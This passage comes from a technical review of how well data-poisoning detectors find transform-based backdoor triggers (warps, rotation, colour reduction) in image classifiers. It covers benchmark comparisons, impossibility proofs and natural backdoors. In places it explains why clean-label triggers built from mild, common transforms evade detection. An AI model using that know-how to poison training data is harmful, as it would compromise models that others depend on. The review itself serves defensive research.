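Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, so its detection rates need a baseline. The two rates imply that it removed exactly that number of images from the class. The next table compares its results with what random removal from the same class would catch, assuming that all the poisoned images came from other classes.

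| Dataset | Trigger | Poisoned share of target class | SPECTRE's detection rate | Random removal | Clean images of the class that SPECTRE removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 9% | 94.8% | 9% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Reduced colour depth | 9% | 98.0% | 9% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Warp | 33% | 53.6% | 33% | 23% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 83% | 82.8% | 83% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | Reduced colour depth | 50% | 93.0% | 50% | 7% |
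| CIFAR-100 | Warp | 50% | 27.2% | 50% | 73% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Patch | 67% | 50.8% | 67% | 98% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Reduced colour depth | 67% | 82.0% | 67% | 36% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Warp | 67% | 67.9% | 67% | 64% |

On Tiny ImageNet, the 68% detection rate for warped images is no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, SPECTRE did worse than chance and removed nearly three quarters of the clean images in the target class. The false positive rate for that test was only 0.7% because its denominator includes the clean images of all 100 classes.

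The patch results are just as poor on these two datasets. SPECTRE estimates what is normal from the target class, which can't work reliably when half or more of that class is poisoned. Only the CIFAR-10 tests meet its assumption that poisoned images are a minority, and there the warp was harder to detect than the other two triggers. SPECTRE still caught most of the colour-reduced images on all three datasets, so it can still work in some cases when a large share of the class is poisoned.

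### Do other experiments agree?

Several other studies tested WaNet. Qi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic signs. Lin and colleagues, who developed RPP, used versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class was 2 or 100 times as large as each of the other nine. Their attacker relabelled images from the small classes as the large class.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 (Yang and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 (Qi and colleagues) | GTSRB (Qi and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 2 to 1 (Lin and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 100 to 1 (Lin and colleagues) |
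|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | – | 87.2% / 48.0% | 54.0% / 49.7% | 60.0% / 8.2% | 30.6% / 5.5% |
| Activation clustering | – | 94.8% / 3.8% | 0% / 3.3% | 58.3% / 6.7% | 32.5% / 6.8% |
| SCAn | 90.0% / 0.0% | 87.7% / 0% | 93.1% / 1.6% | – | – |
| SPECTRE | 53.6% / 2.4% | 88.7% / 22.7% | 0% / 10.2% | – | – |
| Confusion training | 96.8% / 3.2% | 96.5% / 0.3% | 99.6% / 0.6% | 92.5% / 15.7% | 21.6% / 5.2% |
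| RPP | – | – | – | 90.6% / 8.8% | 70.3% / 24.9% |

The two studies report similar results for SCAn and confusion training on ordinary CIFAR-10. SPECTRE's detection rate was much higher in the study by Qi and colleagues, but its false positive rate was also nine times as high. This may be because the studies let SPECTRE remove different numbers of images.

The two studies do conflict over patches. Qi and colleagues report that SCAn found every patched image on CIFAR-10, but in the other study it could not even identify the poisoned class. Qi and colleagues' attack should have been harder to detect, because the number of images that spectral signatures removed implies that they poisoned only about 150 images instead of 500. A difference in the patch, the training or the implementation of SCAn could explain the conflict.

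Activation clustering worked well on warped CIFAR-10 images but caught none of the warped traffic signs. Spectral signatures discarded about half of the clean images in both datasets, so the 54% of poisoned traffic signs it caught is close to chance. Even so, the backdoor's success rate on traffic signs fell from 70% to 7.1% after retraining. The backdoor was already fairly weak, so halving the number of poisoned images may have been enough to disable it. On CIFAR-10, losing half the data reduced accuracy from 93.0% to 87.4%.

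When one class was twice as large as the others, the two classic methods found about as many warped images as patched ones. Activation clustering, for example, caught 58.3% of the warped images and 56.1% of the patched ones. RPP caught somewhat fewer warped images (90.6%) than patched ones (96.7%). When the ratio was 100 to 1, RPP caught 70.3% of the warped images and 100% of the patched ones, and it also flagged a quarter of the clean images in the warping test. Confusion training's detection rate fell to 21.6% for warped images and 0% for patched ones, so the imbalance harmed it more than the choice of trigger did.

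Zhao and Wressnegger tested HARVEY on WaNet with 10% of the data poisoned, and included WaNet's cover images, which are warped differently. On CIFAR-10, HARVEY caught 98.5% of the poisoned images with one network and 99.5% with a smaller one. Its reported precision implies that it also removed about 5% and 11% of the clean images, respectively. On Tiny ImageNet, it caught 99.5% of the poisoned images and removed only about 0.5% of the clean ones. After retraining, the attack succeeded at most 1.2% of the time on these datasets and on GTSRB.

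HARVEY still works when most images in the target class are poisoned, but these results don't show whether it would find warped images at the 1% rate used in most of the SCR tests.

Two other defences that split the data did much worse in the same experiments. DBD, which first trains the model without labels, isolated 86% of the warped images on CIFAR-10 but only 4% on Tiny ImageNet. D-ST, which looks for images whose representations change most under ordinary transformations, isolated 24% on CIFAR-10 and 92% on Tiny ImageNet. On GTSRB, it isolated 80%, but only by setting aside about 80% of the whole dataset, and the backdoor still worked 67% of the time.

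### Confusion training and rotation

Qi and colleagues also tried confusion training on a rotation trigger, which they chose because it adds no obvious artificial pattern. With 1% of the data poisoned, the method caught 83.6% of the rotated images and flagged 2.8% of the clean ones. After retraining, the backdoor worked 7.2% of the time and clean accuracy was 92.9%.

This is a far better ratio than the two classic methods achieved against rotation in 2022, when they discarded 14% to 40% of the clean images. But the datasets and poisoning rates differed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the newer method. Rotation was also harder for confusion training than any attack in its main comparison, where its detection rate was always at least 94%.

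The accuracy suggests the researchers used CIFAR-10. If so, about 80 of the 500 rotated images remained, and the method removed roughly 1,400 clean ones. Gaps at the corners of the rotated images could have made the trigger easier to learn, as in the rotation experiments by Xu and colleagues. Here, they could also have made it easier to find. A small tilt would be a harder test.

### How much does SCR depend on a clean comparison between classes?

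SCR caught more than 99% of the images with either transform on all three datasets, and Yang and colleagues got similar average results across all their attacks with three other types of network. But their paper is a preprint, and they ran all nine detectors themselves and know their own, SCR, best. The attacks also fit SCR's assumption that only one class is a target.

SCR's low false positive rates partly reflect the number of classes, as SPECTRE's did. If SCR flagged only the target class, it removed about 13% of that class's clean images in the warping tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For reduced colour depth, the figure was about 6% on CIFAR-10 but roughly a quarter on the other two datasets. All of these rates are well above the intended 1%.

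Without class screening, SCR has a false positive rate of 47% to 63%, so it finds a shared direction in ordinary classes too. Yang and colleagues attribute this to accidental patterns, but some directions could also reflect real groups of images, such as darker photographs or objects seen from one side. Their experiment does not distinguish between these causes. Either way, a shared direction is weak evidence of poisoning on its own, and SCR works because the shift is much stronger in the target class than in the others.

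A common transform could weaken that contrast. Suppose the median strength of the shifts is 1.0 and the median distance from it is 0.05. SCR examines classes that lie more than ten such distances above the median, so the threshold is 1.5. If natural tilt in many classes raises the median to 1.2 and the distance to 0.15, the threshold rises to 2.7. SCR would then miss a poisoned class with a strength of 2, which it would have examined in the first case.

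### Accuracy after retraining

Yang and colleagues retrained models on the data that remained after SCR and compared them with models trained on three other versions of the data. Their results are averages over all the attacks, so they do not show the separate effects of warping and reduced colour depth.

| Dataset | Images removed | Overall accuracy | Target-class accuracy | Attack success rate |
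|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Those SCR flagged | 94.6% | 93.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Exactly the poisoned ones | 94.9% | 95.3% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random, same number per class as SCR | 94.6% | 92.6% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | None, from an unpoisoned dataset | 95.0% | 92.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Those SCR flagged | 74.8% | 86.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Exactly the poisoned ones | 74.6% | 89.9% | 0.2% |
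| CIFAR-100 | Random, same number per class as SCR | 74.3% | 74.8% | 66.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | None, from an unpoisoned dataset | 74.5% | 87.0% | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | Those SCR flagged | 63.1% | 85.8% | 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Exactly the poisoned ones | 63.0% | 88.2% | 1.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Random, same number per class as SCR | 62.9% | 67.6% | 59.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | None, from an unpoisoned dataset | 63.0% | 82.0% | – |

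SCR lowered the attack success rate slightly more than removing exactly the poisoned images did. It may have done so by also removing clean images of the target class that resembled the poisoned ones, which would make the model less likely to link the trigger to that class.

Target-class accuracy was lower after SCR than after perfect removal, but it roughly matched or exceeded that of a model trained on the unpoisoned dataset. Perfect removal may favour the target class, because most of the deleted images originally came from other classes, which are now smaller. The differences are also uncertain because a Tiny ImageNet class has only 50 test images, so one image changes its accuracy by two percentage points.

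An average also doesn't show whether the retrained model does worse on the tilted or unusually coloured images in a class. A separate test on clean images that naturally carry the trigger would show this.

### Triggers missing from the benchmarks

All four studies include WaNet, but only the SCR comparison includes reduced colour depth, and only the extra test of confusion training includes rotation. None of the reported comparisons covers translation, a uniform colour shift or compression. The warped, colour-reduced and rotated images also had wrong labels, so a detector could benefit from the mismatch between the object and its label.

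The clean images in these tests rarely contain the trigger. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to have WaNet's particular warp, and the standard datasets were not chosen to include many images with reduced colour depth. WaNet's cover images come closest to natural examples of the trigger, but the attacker makes them by varying the warp, so they can't show how a detector would handle a dataset in which leaning signs, warm lighting or repeated compression were common before the attack.

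## Can a planted transform be told apart from a natural feature at all?

Every detector described so far assumes that poisoned images differ from clean ones in a particular way, such as forming a separate group or being easier to learn. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every detector must make such an assumption. In their view a trigger is one more feature of the data, like fur or grass, and a defender who knows nothing about the data or the attack has no grounds for treating it differently.

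Suppose the members of a photography club like to tilt their cameras, and they contribute 100 tilted photographs of dogs, all correctly labelled, to a training set. An attacker who wanted to plant a rotation backdoor could contribute the same 100 photographs. The two training sets would then be identical, so a detector that uses only the images and labels must give the same answer for both, either wrongly flagging the club's photographs or missing the attack.

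Spectral signatures and its successors borrow methods from robust statistics, including SPECTRE's robust estimator. The guarantees of these methods depend on knowing something about how the clean data are distributed, but Khaddaj and colleagues point out that researchers have almost no formal description of that distribution for photographs.

### Hats and tennis balls

In one of two demonstrations on ImageNet, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these images were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat was added to a picture of something else. A cat in a hat is unusual but plausible, and its label is correct, so it is not obvious that a detector should flag it.

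The other demonstration used unmodified training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a photograph could make an ordinary model classify it as "tennis ball", which is one of the ImageNet classes. The paper also cites earlier work in which antlers made CIFAR-10 models more likely to classify other things as deer. By most definitions the tennis ball is a backdoor trigger, although nobody planted it.

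The hats are weaker evidence than the tennis ball because they look only somewhat realistic and a defender with the original photographs could find them. Khaddaj and colleagues expect that careful editing or an image generator would hide them better. The tennis ball shows that a model's response to a trigger does not prove that anyone tampered with the data. Neither trigger is a transform, but a slight tilt or a warm colour cast is more common in photographs than a cat in a hat, so a planted one may be even harder to tell apart from a natural feature.

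### A proof for universal detectors

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove a related result. Clean data points, each an image with its label, come from a distribution *P*₀, and poisoned ones come from another, *P*ᵦ. The detector must decide whether a training set came from *P*₀ alone or from a mixture of the two. It receives the whole training set and an exact description of *P*₀, which no real defender has.

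If there are infinitely many possible data points, then for any such detector there is some clean distribution and some attack for which it does no better than guessing. For real image formats, the number is finite but enormous. A detector that had to be right 90% of the time against every attack, where clean and poisoned data might overlap by as little as 0.1%, would need a training set of at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ CIFAR-10-sized images. More clean reference images do not help, because the proof holds even if the detector is given the exact clean distribution, *P*₀.

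This is a worst case over all possible data and attacks, so it does not show that a given detector will miss a given rotation. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors can work in specific settings, but conclude that each one needs assumptions about the data or the attacker. In a toy example, they shifted the poisoned half of 150 data points so that nothing changed along the one direction the detector examined, and the detector's statistical test found nothing unusual.

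The limit does not apply if clean and poisoned data never overlap, which depends on the labels as well as the images. Correctly labelled data should never contain a stop sign tilted by 45 degrees and labelled as a speed limit, even if tilted signs are common, but it does contain tilted dogs labelled "dog". Clean-label poisoning with a common transform is therefore much closer to the case where detection is impossible than the dirty-label attacks in most experiments are.

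### What existing defences assume

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption they make. Some assume latent separability. Others assume that the trigger has a certain structure, for example that it changes the image only slightly. A large colour shift violates that assumption.

ISPL, a defence from 2021, assumes that training on poisoned images does not improve a model's accuracy on clean ones. This assumption does not depend on what the trigger looks like, so it could apply to a rotation as well as a patch. The assumption can fail for clean-label poisoning, because a correctly labelled poisoned image may still teach the model something useful about its class.

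Certified defences assume that features found in many clean images are enough for good accuracy. The defender trains separate models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. Suppose 35 of 50 models vote "stop sign" and 10 vote "speed limit". Each poisoned image is in the training data of only one model, so 12 poisoned images can switch at most 12 votes, and "stop sign" still wins by 23 to 22. The guarantee holds for any trigger, including any image transform, and the defender doesn't have to identify the poisoned images.

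But it quickly becomes impractical. To withstand 250 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the winning margin would have to exceed 500 votes, so even a unanimous vote would need at least 501 models, each trained on about 100 images. Khaddaj and colleagues note that many features important for accuracy appear in only a few images, and that these defences can certify robustness to only small numbers of poisoned images without losing much accuracy.

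### The strongest feature in the data

A different proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. The argument for this is that any stronger feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's own, and a defence would have no reason to single out the weaker one.

A feature φ is a rule that assigns 1 to images with some property and 0 to all others. Its support is the set of training images to which it assigns 1. For a red-square trigger, the support is every training image with a red square.

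To measure strength, they look at how well models handle images with the feature when the training data contains *k* such images. The measure is the margin, which is the model's score for the image's given label minus its highest score for any other label. A positive margin means that the model predicts the given label. The output function *g*(*k*) is the average margin over images in the support, for models trained on random subsets of the data that contain exactly *k* images with the feature but not the image being tested. The strength is the gain from one more such image:

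*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*).

An attacker might add images of horses with a red square and the label "dog" to the training set. Without these images, a model classifies a horse with a red square as a horse, and the margin for "dog" might be −6. With 100 of them the margin might be −1.00, and with 101 it might be −0.95, so the strength at 100 is 0.05. For a feature such as grass, which hardly affects the prediction, one more image might raise the margin from 3.100 to 3.101, a strength of 0.001. With 500 red-square images, the margin might level off at 5. The backdoor then works perfectly, but the strength is zero because another poisoned image doesn't raise the margin.

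Khaddaj and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that a working backdoor must take *g* from a low value to a high one, so *g* must rise steeply somewhere in between. But *g* may not rise steeply at the *k* where the defender measures it, and it may rise faster for a natural feature.

### Finding the images that support each other

The defender does not know which feature to measure, so the algorithm looks for a set of images that strongly support one another. It starts with datamodels, which are linear formulas that predict an image's margin from the images used in training. Each formula gives every training image a weight, which is roughly the amount by which including it changes the margin. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that a feature's strength is approximately

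(average weight of images with the feature) − (average weight of images without it),

averaged over the margins of all images in its support. If red-square images raise one another's margin by 0.051 each on average, and other images raise it by 0.001, the strength is 0.050.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Train 100,000 models on random halves of the data and fit a datamodel for every image.
2. For each of ten set sizes between 10 and 5,120, start from a random set of images and keep swapping images in and out as long as this raises the set's estimated strength. Repeat this 1,000 times per size.
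3. Score each image by how often it ends up in the final sets, giving more weight to small sets, and remove the 10% of images with the highest scores.

If the trigger is stronger than every other feature of the same size by a large enough margin, and the datamodels are accurate enough, the set with the greatest strength is guaranteed to be exactly the set of poisoned images. The required margin grows with the number of poisoned images and with the datamodels' errors. The guarantee applies only to the exact solution for a known number of poisoned images. Finding that solution is too slow in practice, since a commercial solver took several days on even a simplified version, so the swapping procedure only approximates it.

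### How well it works on patches

The researchers tested the method on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows attack success rates after retraining. Before adding the trigger, the "perturbed" attacks also make the images harder to recognise, as Turner and colleagues did.

| Attack and poisoning rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
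| Wrong labels, trigger A, 1.5% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Wrong labels, trigger A, 5% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Wrong labels, trigger B, 1.5% | 50.5% | 51.3% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Wrong labels, trigger B, 5% | 99.2% | 99.0% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Correct labels, perturbed, 1.5% | 15.7% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Correct labels, perturbed, 5% | 58.6% | 45.4% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
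| Correct labels, unperturbed, 5% | 26.1% | 23.6% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Correct labels, unperturbed, 10% | 50.6% | 44.8% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The new method left every backdoor below 4%. ISPL did slightly better when the labels were wrong, but it left much more of the backdoor in the two unperturbed clean-label attacks, where poisoned images could still help the model learn their class.

Removing a fixed 10% of the training images discards many clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, at most 750 of the 5,000 removed images can be poisoned, so at least 4,250 are clean. Clean accuracy fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points. The method also requires heavy computation. Training the 100,000 models took about a day on 16 graphics processors, even though the images were very small.

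The assumption failed for one attack, trigger A at 5%. The backdoor was already at full effect in models trained on half the data, so its measured strength was close to zero. Even with the true set of poisoned images, the strength estimate separated them from clean images with an AUROC of only 0.61. When the researchers trained the models on 30% of the data instead, the AUROC rose to 0.99. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which images they had poisoned, but a defender would have to try several fractions of the data without knowing which gave the right answer.

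All the triggers were patches: a single black pixel, a small black square, and a set of three patterns, with one in each poisoned training image. The experiments did not include a rotation, warp, colour shift or compression.

### Would a rotation or colour shift be the strongest feature?

A steep rotation could probably be told apart from a natural feature. Wu and colleagues needed only four steeply tilted stop signs for a working backdoor, so *g* must rise quickly over the first few images. A backdoor using strong compression also needed few images. In both cases the strength might be high at first and then fall to nearly zero, as in the attack that violated the assumption.

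Backdoors that use milder transforms look harder to detect. The 15-degree trigger worked less often than steeper ones even with hundreds of poisoned images, so each image added little to the backdoor. Correctly labelled leaning signs act as cover images and weaken the trigger further. The algorithm can pick out any set of images, so it does not have to treat all tilted signs as one group, but the poisoned images have a smaller effect for it to detect.

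A natural feature can also be stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues themselves give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, since each extra photograph greatly improves the model's accuracy on that breed. If the trigger is a mild tilt and is weaker than the rarest breed, the algorithm will remove photographs of that breed first. It can't detect the mistake, because the backdoor is, by assumption, the strongest feature.

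Recent theory suggests the same difference between rare and common transforms. According to *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), the most effective trigger changes the data in the direction where clean data vary least. In the model in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), a trigger's effect depends on its size relative to the natural spread in its direction. If differences in lighting double the spread of clean images along a colour shift, the attacker needs a shift twice as large for the same effect.

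Seddik and Seddik also find that backdooring a network takes a weaker trigger than older theory implied. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many images, the trigger must be ten times as strong for a model with fixed features, but only about three times as strong for one that learns its own features. A fairly mild transform might therefore still work at a low poisoning rate. Both analyses assume bell-shaped data and a trigger that adds the same change to every image, which is true of a uniform colour shift but not of a rotation.

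*BAN* (2024), which introduced a method for detecting backdoored models, provides some evidence in the other direction. It reports that the backdoor's features are more prominent in models attacked with the WaNet warp or reduced colour depth than in those attacked with a patch. But this result concerns the finished model, where a backdoor can be prominent even if each poisoned image contributed little. Measuring *g* directly for a transform would settle the question, and Khaddaj and colleagues' procedure could do this without modification.

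### Backdoors that nobody planted

The tennis ball is one of many such cases. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* searched 56 downloaded models, all trained in the ordinary way, for input changes that would push most inputs into one class. It found 315 of these natural backdoors, with at least one in every model.

For images, they looked for natural counterparts of known attacks and accepted a trigger only if it changed the image no more than the planted version did. On 20 CIFAR-10 models, the best patches they found worked 88% of the time on average. A sunrise-like colour style worked 90% of the time, effects resembling photo filters 68%, and warps only 32%. They suggest warps did poorly because such distortions do not occur in the real world.

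These triggers come from a deliberate search, so an arbitrary photo filter would usually have less effect. Still, if a tester applies a smooth warp and the model assigns nearly every image to one class, poisoning is a reasonable suspicion, because clean models seldom react that way. The same result with a colour style is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned from clean data that this style goes with that class. The study did not search for rotations.

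Seddik and Seddik's formula shows how a trigger can work on a model trained without poisoned images. Suppose a clean classifier is right 97.7% of the time, and a trigger shifts images partly towards the target class, with an alignment of one half. If the shift is four times the natural spread, half the images cross into the target class. Seddik and Seddik do not count this as a backdoor, whereas *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* uses a definition that ignores how the weakness arose. An attacker can exploit the weakness whether or not it was planted, but only a planted backdoor has poisoned images for the defender to remove.

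The study traces most natural backdoors to the dataset. In most cases, triggers built on three models worked more than 70% of the time on five others with different designs but the same training data. A detector that looks for strong features might therefore flag clean images that happen to share a colour style, and deleting them could make the dataset less varied. Retraining the model on images altered by such triggers works better. In one CIFAR-10 model, it cut the success rate of filter effects from 48% to zero and that of the sunrise style from 90% to 36%, while clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

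False alarms have already been a problem in tests of whole models. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe one round of a detection competition in which up to 40% of 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones. Pichler and colleagues say that almost all studies of defences use only backdoored models and never report how often the defences flag clean ones.

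*EX-RAY* tries to separate planted triggers from natural features by comparing two sets of neurons: those that distinguish the original class from the target class, and those that distinguish images with the trigger from the same images without it. If the sets largely overlap, the trigger consists of ordinary differences between the classes and is classified as natural. This removed 78% to 100% of one scanner's false alarms, but the scanner missed up to 30% more of the planted backdoors.

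The comparison should work for a tilted stop sign, because tilt doesn't distinguish stop signs from speed limit signs. It could fail for planes and trucks, which naturally differ in tilt, so a planted tilt that made a model classify trucks as planes might pass as a natural feature.

### What wrong labels give away

A defender can get around the impossibility argument only by using extra knowledge. Against dirty-label transforms, the most useful knowledge is that an image's label is wrong. A tilted stop sign labeled as something else is suspect however common tilted signs are. In the attack by Liu, Yi and colleagues, which relabels high-contrast photographs, the wrong labels are the only evidence of poisoning because the images are unmodified.

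Ordinary labelling mistakes look the same as poisoning, so a defender who removes every image whose label doesn't match its content will also remove some that were mislabelled by accident, which does little harm. The larger weakness is that this check misses clean-label poisoning, which produces no mismatch and also works with compression as the trigger.

### What clean references can show

A defender can use a clean reference set, such as the 30 images per class that SCR uses, to estimate roughly how often a transform occurs naturally, but small sets give poor estimates. If 2% of clean dogs are tilted, a random sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing none, and the defender might conclude that every tilted dog is suspicious. With 300 reference images, that chance falls to about 0.2%.

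Even a large reference set may not identify the poisoned images. Suppose 100 of 5,000 dog images are naturally tilted and an attacker tilts another 500 without changing their labels. Comparison with the reference set would show that 12% is far too many. But if the attacker used the same range of angles as the natural tilts and left no other trace, each tilted image has a five-in-six chance of being poisoned, and the defender can't tell which ones are. Deleting all 600 would remove the backdoor, but also every natural example of a tilted dog. The defender could instead keep them and add tilted, correctly labelled images of other classes, so that a tilt no longer predicts the label "dog".

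### What known symmetries allow

A defender often knows that some changes should not affect the model's answer, such as rotating a stop sign. After training a model on the suspect data, the defender could rotate clean images through 360 degrees and check whether, at some angle, the model assigns images from many classes to the same class. Because this tests the backdoor's effect, it would also work for clean-label poisoning, and it would reveal the target class and the approximate angle. The defender could then examine only the training images of that class near that angle.

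To use the test, the defender has to guess the type of transform. The test also assumes that the change does not affect the correct label, which is false for the direction of an arrow or the colour of a road sign. For colour shifts, natural backdoors could produce the same result in a clean model, so the defender would need to compare the model with others trained on trusted data.

### What collection records could add

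Records of how the images were collected can distinguish a planted transform from a natural feature even when the two look identical. If a fixed camera took all the photographs, none should be tilted by 45 degrees. In most of the compression experiments by Yang, Nguyen and colleagues, a defender who knew that the original images had never been JPEGs could have searched for JPEG artefacts.

A record of who supplied each image could help even with clean-label poisoning. If one contributor sent 500 of the 600 tilted dogs, the defender could set that contributor's images aside and keep the other 100. That would also penalise the photography club, and an attacker could spread the images over many accounts. Images collected from the web often have no reliable record of where they came from. Records don't help if the attacker publishes the whole dataset, as the rotation attack with cover images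 by Xu and colleagues requires.
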